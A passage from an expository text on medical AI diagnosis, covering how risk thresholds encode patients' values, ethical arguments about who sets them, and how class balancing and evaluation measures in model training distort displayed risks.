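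Developers of diagnostic tools have the same difficulty. Suppose 1,000 past patients had scans that look alike. Of these, 30 clearly had cancer and 20 had growths that pathologists disagree about how to classify. A developer who labels the 20 as healthy will report a risk of 3% for the next such patient, and one who labels them as cancer will report 5%. If that patient's threshold is 4%, whether she should act depends on the label the developer chose.

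Jeffrey could answer that the tool should report the clear and the doubtful cases separately. That would work here, but a model usually depends on too many doubtful choices to show them all on a screen. His advice does free the developer from choosing a cost ratio, and calibration is a target that doesn't depend on one. But the developer must still decide what event the probability refers to and how well supported it has to be before a patient sees it.

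### McDougall on fixed and covert values

Developers who rank a patient's options make a larger value judgement. McDougall (2019) raised this problem in *Computer knows best?*, using the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that ranked cancer treatments. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) quotes her description of the program. It took the patient's details from the medical record, and the doctor checked them. It then sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), based on training by oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The ranking used disease-free survival, and doctors could look up side effects such as vomiting and anaemia separately.

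A patient who would give up some months of life to avoid harsh side effects might want treatments ranked differently. McDougall argues that if the values in ranking software are fixed and covert, medicine could move back towards paternalism, with "computer knows best" replacing "doctor knows best". She proposes "value-flexible" AI, which would respond to each patient's values and goals and help the doctor discuss them with the patient.

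Fixing a tool's values and hiding them are separate faults. England's 3% threshold for cancer referral is fixed but public, so a patient who knows about it can ask her GP for an exception. If the cut-off were hidden, she wouldn't know there was an exception to ask for. Publishing a hidden cut-off would end the secrecy but wouldn't make the tool more flexible.

Di Nucci and colleagues stress that advice is not a decision, and that in theory the oncologist and the patient keep their authority. They nevertheless share part of the worry. Once a company chooses disease-free survival as the measure, a goal that people used to argue about becomes the default. A doctor who defends a treatment as "Watson's first choice" also appeals to an absent authority that the patient can't question. McDougall (2019) rejects the charge of alarmism and says in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that such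 systems bring opportunities for shared decisions as well as risks.

An interview on DataEthics.eu makes the opposite complaint, that including patients' wishes in Watson's calculation might make its advice opaque and no longer purely medical. This is despite the interview's claim that Watson could take account of those wishes better than overworked oncologists can. The objection is fair when a single ranking blends evidence and preferences, but a diagnostic tool can avoid the problem by showing the patient's risk and her threshold as separate numbers.

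Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose testing a tool's effect on autonomy by measuring value-congruence, or how well patients' choices match what they say matters to them. The measure comes from research on patient decision aids, such as leaflets and videos that explain the options. For a diagnostic tool, researchers could check whether patients whose risk is above their own threshold have the biopsy. The result would be only as reliable as the stated thresholds, which vary with the wording of the question.

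### The argument from the patient's values

Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski applied this concern to diagnosis in 2022, with breast screening as their main example. Their argument has four premises, although they do not list them and the third is mostly implicit in what they say about autonomy:

1. A cut-off that turns a probability into a recommendation weighs missed disease against false alarms.
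2. Patients can reasonably weigh these errors differently.
3. The person who lives with the outcome has authority over the weights.
4. Software can respect her weights, either by displaying the probability or by adjusting the cut-off.

They conclude that developers should not build a single cut-off into the software for everyone. They compare six ways of organising screening:

| Pathway | Patient's values recorded? | What the AI provides | Who decides whether to recall her |
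|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Probability of cancer | Clinician, who knows her values |
| B | Yes | Recommendation tailored to her values | Clinician, who can overturn it |
| C | No | Probability of cancer | Clinician, who doesn't know her values |
| D | No | Recommendation from a fixed cut-off | Clinician, who can overturn it |
| E | No | Recommendation from a fixed cut-off | No human |
| F | Yes | Recommendation tailored to her values | No human |

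Birch and colleagues favour pathways A and B. They reject C, which is close to what Jeffrey recommended, because it leaves the judgement to a clinician who knows nothing about what the patient wants. They reject F because patients currently want a human reader. *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that patient groups at two universities opposed leaving the doctor out. Most respondents to a survey of American patient-advocacy groups also worried that a reader or an algorithm might hide uncertainty about their scans from them.

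Birch and colleagues suggest recording patients' values with a questionnaire like those financial advisers give investors. Before the scan, a woman would answer questions about false alarms, missed cancers, extra years of life in good or poor health, and overdiagnosis (finding a cancer that would never have harmed her). She might say, for instance, how strongly she agrees that she would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than have a cancer missed. She could also override her usual attitude on a particular occasion, as a bold investor might be careful with one sum of money.

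The questionnaire asks patients whether they agree with statements, so someone has to convert their answers into a threshold, and it is easy to choose a strange one. Stanford HAI suggests that software might use a threshold of 90% or more for a patient who dislikes treatment. At 90%, the threshold formula implies that the patient considers a needless follow-up nine times as bad as a missed cancer. Hardly anyone who comes for screening can believe that. The questionnaire would need another step that shows the patient what her threshold implies and lets her change it.

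### Objections to the premises

One objection is that a cut-off imposes nothing on a patient, because her doctor can always overrule the software. This may be true in a consultation, but it is much less true in screening, where a woman whose scan falls below the cut-off gets an all-clear and there may be no conversation in which anyone could overrule it. In the usual arrangement that Stanford HAI describes, even the doctor sees only the recommendation, not the probability or threshold behind it.

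Patients' preferences may also be too weak to base a threshold on. Many people have never heard of overdiagnosis, some have no preference between the errors, and answers change with how the question is framed. Birch and colleagues accept these points and ask for trials of the questionnaire, better information for patients, and a sensible default for anyone who has no view or would prefer not to give one.

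A patient's ignorance is a poor reason to disregard their threshold, because a doctor can explain the facts and ask again. Framing is a harder problem, because a patient whose answer depends on how the question is worded may have no settled threshold. But doctors' thresholds are unstable too, as the Cleveland Clinic study of blood thinners showed, so framing is no reason to prefer the doctor's number. It does justify asking patients for less precision, for instance by using the questionnaire only to identify those with unusual thresholds.

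The claim that the patient has authority over the weights needs its own argument. *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* (Makins, 2023) gives two reasons for doctors to defer to what patients value. The first is autonomy, the right to make one's own decisions where possible. The second is beneficence, the duty to do what is good for the patient. Deferring serves this duty because either a patient's good consists in getting what she prefers, or her preferences are good evidence of it, since she is in the best position to judge.

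Critics of Makins reply that health may have an objective measure, and that a patient's preferences can conflict with it. This reply is strongest when the patient does not care about her health at all. It is less convincing when either error would damage her health. Comparing a surgical complication with a late diagnosis requires deciding how much weight to give each, and it isn't obvious that experts can discover the right weights without consulting anyone's values.

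A clinician's duty not to harm is a stronger limit. Patients who can decide for themselves may refuse almost any procedure but generally have no right to demand one, so a patient has more authority to raise her threshold than to lower it. She can raise it as far as she likes by declining, but she can't make a surgeon operate at a risk so low that the surgeon thinks the operation would do more harm than good. She still has plenty of choice with ovarian tumours, since clinicians considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. Effects on other patients set a further limit, because her values determine how bad each error is for her but not who should get a scarce appointment.

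Software also probably cannot always respect a patient's weights. If a model's training data were few or unrepresentative, a range may convey the uncertainty better than a single probability. Suppose a patient's estimated risk is 4% but could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 7%. She can ignore the range if her threshold is 1% or 10%, but at 5% she has no clear answer, and a tailored recommendation would conceal that from her. A clinician on pathway A could show her the range, while pathway B would need a third output to mark a close call.

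There is little evidence yet on how such tools affect patients. *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which only six were experiments. It describes several designs that record preferences, including one for joint replacement in which patients rate how much pain relief they want, how much time off they would take to recover and how much surgical risk they would accept. In one trial, patients with advanced knee arthritis felt more informed and involved when they used a decision aid of this kind. The review is optimistic overall, but it cites concerns that AI may make patients more passive and that current systems cannot fully take in facts such as a patient's personality or life situation.

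### Whether tailoring would widen inequality

In the bowel screening experiment by Boone and colleagues, the patients who refused to trade were older, poorer and less educated than the rest. If software followed their answers, these groups would have more cancers found and many more needless tests. Whether that would be unfair depends on why they gave those answers.

Suppose that 100 women, whose risk of cancer averages 4%, all give a threshold of 2%. If they mean it, testing them all has a net benefit of 4 − 96/49, or about 2 net true positives, by their own standards. If they misunderstood the question and would choose 10% once informed, the net benefit is 4 − 96/9, or about −6.7, which is as bad as missing almost seven cancers. In this example, following a mistaken answer does more harm than ignoring a sincere one.

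A patient's threshold can also reflect disadvantage even when she understands the trade-off. A woman who would lose a week's pay by having a biopsy has a good reason to want a higher threshold. Using her threshold in the software would respect her choice, but it would also delay her diagnosis because she lacks sick pay. Providing sick pay would be a better remedy than using a different threshold.

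A fixed cut-off doesn't treat groups equally either. Professionals usually choose it, so it suits patients who weigh errors as professionals do. Confident patients may get around it by pressing for a second opinion or paying for a private scan, whereas a clinic that uses a questionnaire at least asks everyone. Tailoring the threshold seems most likely to widen inequality if patients fill in the questionnaire alone. A clinic could compare patients' thresholds by schooling and income before and after someone explains the consequences. If a gap then closed, it would have come mainly from misunderstanding.

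### Attitudes to risk

The threshold formula assumes that people weigh each outcome strictly by its probability. Many decision theorists now doubt that a rational person must do this. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, imagines a patient who values every year of life equally. With one treatment she would certainly lose two years, and with another she would have a 10% chance of losing 18. She would lose fewer years on average with the second, 1.8, but it seems perfectly reasonable to refuse it.

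Lara Buchak, a philosopher at Princeton, represents such caution with a risk function, *r*. For an option with two possible outcomes, its value is:

value = worse outcome + *r*(probability of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

If *r*(*x*) = *x*, this is the ordinary average. If *r*(*x*) = *x*², the worse outcome gets extra weight. A 90% chance of losing nothing then counts as 0.81, so the gamble is as bad as losing 18 − 0.81 × 18 = 3.4 years for certain. The patient therefore chooses the certain loss of two years.

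The same function changes a diagnostic threshold. With the costs used earlier for ovarian tumours, an operation costs 15 if the woman has cancer and 5 if she doesn't, while no operation costs 95 or 0. Having no cancer is better in both cases, so the two options are equally good when:

*r*(1 − *t*) = B / (H + B) = 80/85 = 0.94

Two women who agree exactly on how bad every outcome would be can still have different thresholds if their attitudes to risk differ. For a woman who is neutral about risk, *t* is 5.9%, as before. For one with *r*(*x*) = *x*², 1 − *t* is the square root of 0.94, so *t* is about 3.0%.

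Software designers therefore need to be careful about what they ask patients. A woman who states her threshold directly has already allowed for her attitude to risk. If she instead rates how bad each outcome would be, and the software calculates a threshold with the usual formula, the calculation assumes that she is neutral about risk.

Makins thinks that doctors should defer to patients' attitudes to risk for the same two reasons that they should defer to patients' values, but only to attitudes that patients endorse on reflection. So a doctor should not follow the caution of a patient who always plays safe but wishes she didn't. Critics object that doctors can't easily discover or verify which attitudes a patient endorses, and that there is no obvious place to stop, since people can have wishes about their wishes. They add that the rule is more paternalistic than it looks, because it narrows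 what counts as an autonomous choice.

Thoma thinks the case for deferring to a patient's caution depends largely on what kind of attitude that caution is. Some people may dislike taking chances in itself, and a doctor who gambles on their behalf deprives them of something they value even if the gamble succeeds. Buchak instead sees caution as a way of pursuing one's ends. On her view, a patient whose doctor gambled and won got everything she wanted, so it is less clear that the doctor owed her any deference. The dispute matters a great deal when someone else has to choose for the patient, but little when she can accept or decline a test herself.

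Caution can also favour different options. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, and the doctor recommends no drugs and close monitoring. Both recommendations are cautious, one about the clot and the other about bleeding. A questionnaire that asked only how much risk the patient likes to take wouldn't help, because the doctor needs to know which harm the patient fears more. Pozzi and colleagues think the doctor should treat the disagreement as information, without automatically deferring to the system or overruling it, and might settle on a short course of blood thinners.

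### What could justify a default

Some patients will not give a threshold, so an adjustable tool needs a default that someone can justify. According to Thoma, Buchak proposes following a person's attitude to risk when it is known and otherwise choosing as the most cautious reasonable person would. No reasonable person could then complain that the choice was too cautious, whereas a cautious person could complain about a gamble. In a 2026 talk, Buchak closely linked the problem of taking risks for someone else to that of distributing benefits and burdens between people.

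Thoma sees no explanation for the asymmetry between the two complaints. A woman who has an unnecessary operation could reasonably object that a less cautious default would have spared her. Buchak's rule would lower the default for ovarian tumours to 3% or less, and it isn't clear what the rule would recommend for the patient with the lung clot.

A default seems easier to defend as the best guess at what informed patients would choose, adjusted so that a wrong guess does little harm. The usual 10% cut-off for ADNEX does fairly well by this standard. On Wynants and colleagues' figures, it does very little harm to women with thresholds of 6% or 31%, but for women with a 40% threshold it yields about 2.2 fewer net true positives per 100 than a 31% cut-off would.

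If the default is well chosen, there is less practical reason to ask every patient for their own threshold. There is still just as much reason to tell patients the default, so that those with unusual thresholds can ask for a different cut-off.

### Four test cases

Two women each have an ovarian tumour with a 4% risk of cancer, but one has a threshold of 3% and the other has a threshold of 6%. If patients' own thresholds count, the surgeon should offer the first an operation and advise the second to wait. Giving both the same advice would go against what one of them wants. Different advice can look unfair because their tumours are equally dangerous, but neither woman takes anything from the other unless operations are scarce. The choice matters little, however, when the risk is this close to a woman's threshold. If the first woman is refused an operation, she loses (0.04 − 0.03)/0.97, or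 about 1% of the value of finding a cancer. For a woman with a threshold of 20%, an operation at the same 4% risk would do net harm equal to 20% of that value.

An unconscious patient can't state a threshold. Makins points out that advance directives carry legal weight even when they seem unwise, but few are likely to mention false alarms. Relatives may know the patient well enough to help, if doctors ask what she would choose and not what the relatives think best. Thoma cites a meta-analysis in which people's decisions for others bore little relation to their predictions of what those others would choose. Giorgetti and colleagues mention methods that estimate a patient's values from those of similar patients. Such an estimate might improve on a general default, but if it relied on income or schooling, it would apply a group's average to someone whose values may differ. In an emergency, doctors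 will often have to use the default.

When a patient is a child, parents make the choice but the child lives with the result. Parents have this authority because they are responsible for the child's welfare, so they have less freedom than they do over their own bodies. A mother who would refuse a biopsy for herself at a 20% risk of cancer can't automatically apply that threshold to her daughter. It would make sense to hold parents to a narrower range around the default and to give the child's own view more weight as she grows up. Some parents already fear losing their say. Giorgetti and colleagues describe a survey in which parents who rated shared decisions highly were less open to AI in their children's care.

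In infectious disease, other people bear part of the harm from a missed case. Suppose a man with a suspicious chest X-ray would accept nine needless follow-up tests to find one case of tuberculosis, a threshold of 10%. If each missed case would infect one other person, and that person's illness is as bad as his own, finding a case is worth twice as much. That justifies 18 needless tests per case found, and the threshold falls to 1/19, or about 5%. At a risk of 7%, the test is not worthwhile by his own values, but it is once the other person's interests are counted. A clinic can justify offering him the test and urging him to accept, though compelling him would need a further argument. There is also good reason to pay him for his time and any lost wages, since he would be giving them up mainly to protect others.

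## Cost trade-offs fixed during training

A patient can apply her own threshold only if the number a tool shows her estimates her actual risk. Developers can distort that estimate long before a hospital buys the tool, through how they define the disease, weight or balance their data, and choose among candidate models. Each of these choices can fix a cost ratio, but the people making them often see them as purely technical.

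### Labels and missing patients

Some ovarian tumours are borderline, meaning their cells look abnormal but do not invade the surrounding tissue. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) counted borderline tumours as malignant when they built small ovarian cancer models to study training methods. This label treats missing a borderline tumour as being as bad as missing an invasive cancer, while labelling it benign would treat operating on it as being as pointless as operating on a benign cyst.

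Suppose instead that operating on a borderline tumour has a benefit of 20, between the benefit of 80 for a cancer and the harm of 5 for a benign tumour used above. For a woman with a 2% chance of invasive cancer and a 5% chance of a borderline tumour, surgery has an expected benefit of 2.6 and an expected harm of 4.7, so she should wait. For a woman with chances of 4% and 10%, the expected benefit is 5.2 and the expected harm is 4.3, so she should have the operation. With a 6% cut-off, a model that counts borderline tumours as malignant recommends surgery for both women (at 7% and 14%), and a model that counts them as benign recommends it for neither (at 2% and 4%). The full ADNEX model avoids this problem by distinguishing borderline tumours from several kinds of cancer.

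The same data included only women who had surgery, because the laboratory has to examine a tumour to settle what it was. Women whose doctors thought it safe to leave the tumour alone are missing, so the surgeons' past thresholds for operating affect the model's estimates. A risk of 6% from such a model describes women whom surgeons chose to operate on, and probably overstates the risk for a similar woman whom they would have sent home.

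Labels are sometimes chosen for purely statistical reasons. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* proposes redefining the outcome by quantiles so that neither class is rare. If the lightest quarter of babies were labeled as cases, the model would estimate a baby's chance of being in that quarter, so a threshold that doctors had chosen for low birth weight would no longer apply.

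### What a class weight does to the displayed risk

Training adjusts a model to minimize a total penalty, the loss, over past patients. With the log loss, a common choice, the penalty for a patient given a risk of *q* is −log *q* if she had the disease and −log(1 − *q*) if she didn't. Developers who worry about missed cases often multiply the penalty for diseased patients by a weight, *w*.

Take a large group of similar patients whose true risk is *p*. The average penalty for giving them all a risk of *q* is:

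−*w* × *p* × log *q* − (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *q*)

It is smallest where *wp*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which gives:

*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

Without a weight (*w* = 1), the best the model can do is output the true risk. With one, it multiplies the odds of disease by *w*. A cut-off of 0.5 on *q* then flags everyone for whom *wp* is at least 1 − *p*, which means everyone with a true risk of at least 1/(1 + *w*). This is the threshold formula again, with the weight as the cost ratio. With the ratio of 16 from the ovarian example, patients would see these numbers:

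| True risk | Displayed "risk" with a weight of 16 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 6% | 51% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 94% |

The weight does no harm to a woman who accepts the ratio of 16 and sees only the recommendation, but it misleads anyone who reads *q* as a probability. A surgeon who knows that 6% is the right threshold and applies it to *q* counts the costs twice. The surgeon would then operate at a true risk of about 0.4%, accepting some 250 unneeded operations to find one more cancer. A woman who applies her own threshold of 31% to *q* would agree to surgery at a true risk of 2.7%.

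The weight should also be the ratio of benefit to harm, which is easily confused with the ratio of the two errors' costs. In the ovarian example, a missed cancer costs 95 and an unneeded operation costs 5, so the ratio of the errors' costs is 19. But a detected cancer still costs 15, so the benefit of detecting it is 80 and the right weight is 16. If treatment worked badly and a detected cancer cost 55, the right weight would be 8, but the ratio of the errors' costs would still be 19.

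### Elkan's theorem and his advice

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out how to change the training data so that a learning algorithm with a built-in threshold *p*₀ acts at a different threshold, *p*\*. The number of healthy patients should be multiplied by:

[*p*\* / (1 − *p*\*)] × [(1 − *p*₀) / *p*₀]

Most algorithms have a built-in threshold of 0.5, which makes the second factor 1. For a target threshold of 1/17, or about 6%, the developer would keep one in 16 healthy patients in the training data, or keep them all and give each a weight of 1/16. In principle, either has the same effect as giving each diseased patient a weight of 16.

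After proving the theorem, Elkan advised against relying on it. Changing the proportions of sick and healthy patients in the training data changes only the estimated base rate in classifiers that model each class separately, and it has little effect on how a decision tree grows. He recommended training on the data as they are and then using the estimated probabilities to work out the best decision. He noted, however, that the proportions matter a great deal when an algorithm prunes a finished tree to simplify it. If a disease is rare, the popular algorithm C4.5 often prunes the tree to a single node that classifies everyone as healthy.

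### Balancing the classes

Medical datasets usually contain fewer diseased patients than healthy ones, and many developers treat this "class imbalance" as a defect to fix before training. Random undersampling discards healthy patients' records until the two classes are the same size. Random oversampling duplicates diseased patients' records. SMOTE, the best-known method, creates artificial records of diseased patients by picking points between two similar real ones.

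Balancing the classes is equivalent to giving each positive case a weight of (1 − prevalence)/prevalence, which is 4 when the prevalence is 20% and 99 when it is 1%. A cut-off of 0.5 after balancing therefore puts the threshold at the prevalence, whatever the disease or treatment. The "balanced" option in the widely used library scikit-learn computes such weights automatically, and readers of a study may never learn that its classes were balanced. Most of the studies on death within 30 days of surgery reviewed in *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* had severe imbalance, but only some reported resampling or weighting.

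Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested all three methods with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a patient's predictors. Their data came from 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of whom had a malignancy. They trained the models on four fifths of the women and tested them on the rest, using three predictors that included age and the tumour's diameter.

Balancing did not help the models rank patients. The AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher risk than a random patient without it, was between 0.79 and 0.80 with every method. Without balancing, a cut-off of 50% gave a sensitivity of only 31% and a specificity of 96%. Results like this lead people to balance their data. Balancing raised the sensitivity to about 70% and lowered the specificity to about 75%, but lowering the cut-off to 19%, the prevalence in the training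 set, had practically the same effect without balancing.

The displayed risks were much too high after balancing. At thresholds of 30% and above, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so patients would have done better if nobody had received the intervention. This happens because, with a weight of 4.2, reweighting turns a true risk of about 9% into a displayed risk of 30%.

The formula also predicts the size of the distortion in the simulations, which covered 24 scenarios with 2,000 runs each. The calibration intercept measures how far predictions need to move, in log odds, to be right on average. If balancing multiplies the odds by *w*, the intercept should be −ln *w*, which is −0.85 at a prevalence of 30%, −2.2 at 10% and −4.6 at 1%. The median intercepts were at or below −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5, respectively. Balancing never raised the median AUC.

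### Confirmation in other data, and where the formula fails

Later work has mostly confirmed these results. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models for ten clinical tasks on data from 605,842 patients. Resampling produced a median change in AUC of 0.01 or less and worsened the Brier score. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) describe a comparison of 1,566 clinical models in which undersampling and oversampling generally inflated the predicted risks without improving AUC.

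However, the distortion is not always the one that the formula predicts. Here are some of the intercepts that Andersen and colleagues report, next to the value of −ln *w*:

| Task and model | Prevalence | Predicted intercept | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
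| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.51 | −1.36 | −2.04 |
| Death in intensive care within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Logistic regression behaves almost exactly as predicted. The more flexible models in the other three rows follow the formula after undersampling, but often not after oversampling or SMOTE. A likely reason is that a flexible model can fit each duplicated patient individually, so copying a patient 20 times has little effect on the estimated risk of similar patients.

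This matters to anyone who wants the true risk back. Solving the reweighting formula for *p* gives:

*p* = *q* / (*q* + *w* × (1 − *q*))

With a weight of 16, a displayed 50% becomes 5.9% again. The inverse never changes the order of the patients, so the AUC stays the same, and it needs no new data. But it restores calibration only if the developer knows the weight, the training sample changed only the proportions of sick and healthy patients and not what the patients in each class look like, and the weight had its full effect on the model. For the oversampled intensive care model in the last row, the inverse would subtract 3.03 from the log odds when 0.91 was needed, leaving the predicted odds of death about eight times too low.

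Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, applied the inverse correction to models trained with SMOTE. The expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. Liu's explanation is that SMOTE fails the second condition because its synthetic patients change what a diseased patient looks like. Fitting a new curve from predicted to observed risk, using patients held back from training, reduced the error to 0.026.

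In the same experiments, which used random forests and boosted trees on five datasets, class weights raised calibration error only slightly, from 0.052 to 0.058. The third condition probably explains this. When a random forest's trees grow until every final branch contains only sick or only healthy patients, weights cannot change the proportions in those branches, and applying the inverse would make nearly correct risks badly wrong.

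Undersampling did far more damage, raising the error to 0.186 on average. In one dataset with 34 positive cases among 2,417, the error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the training set shrinking to about 50 cases, because a model trained on another sample of that size did just as badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing. By the reweighting formula, balancing alone would raise the predicted risk for a case with the average risk of 1.4% to 50%, which is enough to explain an error that large.

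Recalibration on held-out data is the more reliable repair, but it is incomplete. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that shifting the intercept corrected the average risk, but models trained with SMOTE still gave risks that were too extreme at both ends. Simulations cited by Intharah and colleagues, covering several machine learning algorithms, also found that recalibration could not always undo the damage. In Liu's experiments, the recalibrated SMOTE models were better calibrated than the untouched models, but the untouched models had not been recalibrated.

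### Why balancing looked so successful

Many papers recommend balancing, which is odd if it does so little. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 studies that tested balancing methods. None reported a measure of calibration, and only three compared the new method with simply moving the cut-off. Of the 69 that proposed a method, 68 found their own to be the best overall.

The choice of measure explains much of this. The popular G-mean is the square root of sensitivity times specificity, calculated at a cut-off of 0.5. Balancing moves the cut-off from 0.5 to the prevalence, which tends to raise the G-mean. In the survey's own benchmark, SMOTE beat untouched data on the G-mean in 83.5% of comparisons, but on the AUC in only 49.7%. With two strong algorithms, tuning the cut-off on untouched data gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did.

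Resampling did raise the AUC in some studies. Intharah and colleagues report that in the largest independent benchmark, which covers 104 datasets, oversampling raised the average AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for single decision trees. A better cut-off can't produce these gains, because the AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off. In Liu's experiments, SMOTE raised the AUC from 0.850 to 0.867. Andersen and colleagues found one clear exception in their own study, a random forest that predicts low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

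The benchmark with 104 datasets included no strong tree ensembles, and studies that include them generally find that the advantage disappears. Changing the training data seems to help mainly when the model is too crude to learn the pattern of risk from the original data.

### Training for the region around the threshold

The best argument for putting costs into training concerns crude models, which are too simple for their task or have too few patients to learn from. Such a model will be wrong about some patients, and David Hand and Veronica Vinciotti argued in 2003 that it should therefore be most accurate near the threshold for the decision. If a woman will have surgery at any risk above 6%, it makes no difference to her whether the model confuses 60% with 80%, but confusing 4% with 10% could change whether she has surgery.

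In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues give the theoretical reason. If the threshold is fixed, the model only needs to put patients on the side of it that matches their true risk, and can otherwise be badly calibrated. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a band, the model needs to be calibrated throughout the band.

Suppose that 1,000 women fall into three groups according to a blood marker:

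| Marker | Women | With cancer | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Middle | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| High | 200 | 120 | 60% |

Suppose also that the model may ask only one yes-or-no question about the marker. Trained with the ordinary log loss, it will ask whether the marker is high, because that separates the risks best overall. It then gives the other 800 women a risk of 5%. With a 6% threshold none of them has surgery, although 300 of them should. A model trained for this threshold would ask whether the marker is low, and would flag the other 500. The net benefits per 100 women are:

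| Model | Own threshold 6% | Own threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|
| General: "Is the marker high?" | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| Tailored to 6%: "Is the marker low?" | 12.8 | 6.3 |
| Reports all three risks | 12.8 | 10.0 |

For women with a 6% threshold, tailoring gains 1.3 net true positives per 100. Changing the general model's cut-off could not achieve this, because that model merges the low and middle groups. But women with a 20% threshold lose 3.8 per 100, almost three times as much, because the tailored model merges the middle and high groups. A model that separates all three groups works for everyone, and tailoring does not improve it.

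A class weight would not have produced the tailored model. Even with a weight of 16 on the women with cancer, a model that checks whether the marker is high has the lower log loss, because accuracy far above the threshold still reduces the loss. Tailored methods instead give more weight to patients near the threshold, sick or healthy. Karapanagiotis and colleagues published a version for Bayesian models, Tailored Bayes, in 2023. It weights each patient using a first estimate of her risk. *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (2025), which cites Tailored Bayes, applies a related idea to simple risk scores by choosing the score and its thresholds together.

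The formula for a mismatched cut-off gives the most that tailoring could gain, because tailoring can recover only what the general model loses by putting patients on the wrong side of the threshold. In the example, 30 of every 100 women are on the wrong side, each with a 10% risk, and they account for the whole gain of 1.3. Tailoring has less to gain with ADNEX. At a 6% threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 38.7 per 100 women, compared with 41.0 for a perfect model, and closing most of that 2.3 gap would probably require better predictors.

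A general loss also builds in a weighting of thresholds. Under the cost assumptions that make the Brier score weight every threshold equally, the log loss gives a threshold *c* a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), so it counts decisions at 6% about 4.4 times as heavily as decisions at 50%. This difference has no practical effect with plenty of data and a flexible model, because the true risks minimise both losses. With a crude model, whichever loss the developer picks will favour some people's thresholds over others'.

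Tailoring therefore makes sense when the model is too simple or has too little data to be accurate at every level of risk, the patients it is used for have similar thresholds, and the developer knows roughly what those thresholds are. A model may have to be simple so that doctors can calculate the score by hand. ADNEX meets none of these conditions well, with reasonable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. A score that helps GPs apply England's 3% rule for cancer referral comes closer to meeting them.

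### Costs implied by the measure that picks the model

Even a team that doesn't adjust its training data or loss function must choose among candidate models, and it usually picks the one that scores highest on some measure. Each common measure implies a cost ratio, which one can find by working out how high a patient's risk *p* must be for flagging one more such patient to improve the score.

Flagging a patient whose probability of disease is *p* raises accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, on average if *p* is above one half. It raises the Youden index on average if *p* is above the prevalence, because flagging a sick patient adds more to sensitivity when there are few sick patients. The F1 score is 2 × true positives / (patients flagged + patients with the disease). Flagging the patient adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises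 the score if *p* is more than half the current F1 score.

| Measure | Cut-off that maximises it | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 1 |
| Youden index or balanced accuracy | The prevalence | (1 − prevalence) / prevalence |
| F1 | Half the best F1 score | 2 / F1 − 1 |

In bowel screening, where 0.2% of people have cancer, the Youden index implies that finding one more cancer is worth 499 false positives. For the ADNEX data, the figure was 1.4. The difference comes from how common cancer is in each group, not from the value of finding it. In their review of 32 performance measures, Van Calster and colleagues object to confusing prevalence with the harm of each error. Prevalence is a matter of epidemiology, whereas the harm of an error depends on the decision that follows.

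F1's cost ratio depends on how good the model is. A model with a best F1 score of 0.2 has a cut-off of half that, 10%, and a ratio of 9. If the developers improve the model until the score is 0.8, the cut-off rises to 40% and the ratio falls to 1.5, as though missed disease had become less serious. Van Calster and colleagues say F1 works properly when the threshold equals the prevalence. This is nearly right for their simulated patients, where the prevalence is 30% and half the F1 score is 28%, but it isn't true in general.

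Measures such as accuracy and F1 can still favour a wrong model when the clinical threshold is fixed first. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure proper if, on average, no wrong model can beat the true probabilities. They simulated 2,000 datasets with known risks and a decision threshold of 10%, and compared the true model with ten distorted ones. The true model classified 41% of patients correctly. One distorted model, which pushed every risk below 50% towards zero and every other risk towards one, classified 74% correctly, but its net benefit was 9.6 per 100, against 23.1 for the true model. Of the 32 measures reviewed, F1 did worst on the review's two criteria, because it isn't proper and it mixes statistical accuracy with clinical value without any explicit costs.

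The same thing happened with real patients. In a group of 894 women, ADNEX underestimated the risk of cancer, and Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it. They then compared the two versions at the usual 10% cut-off:

| | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
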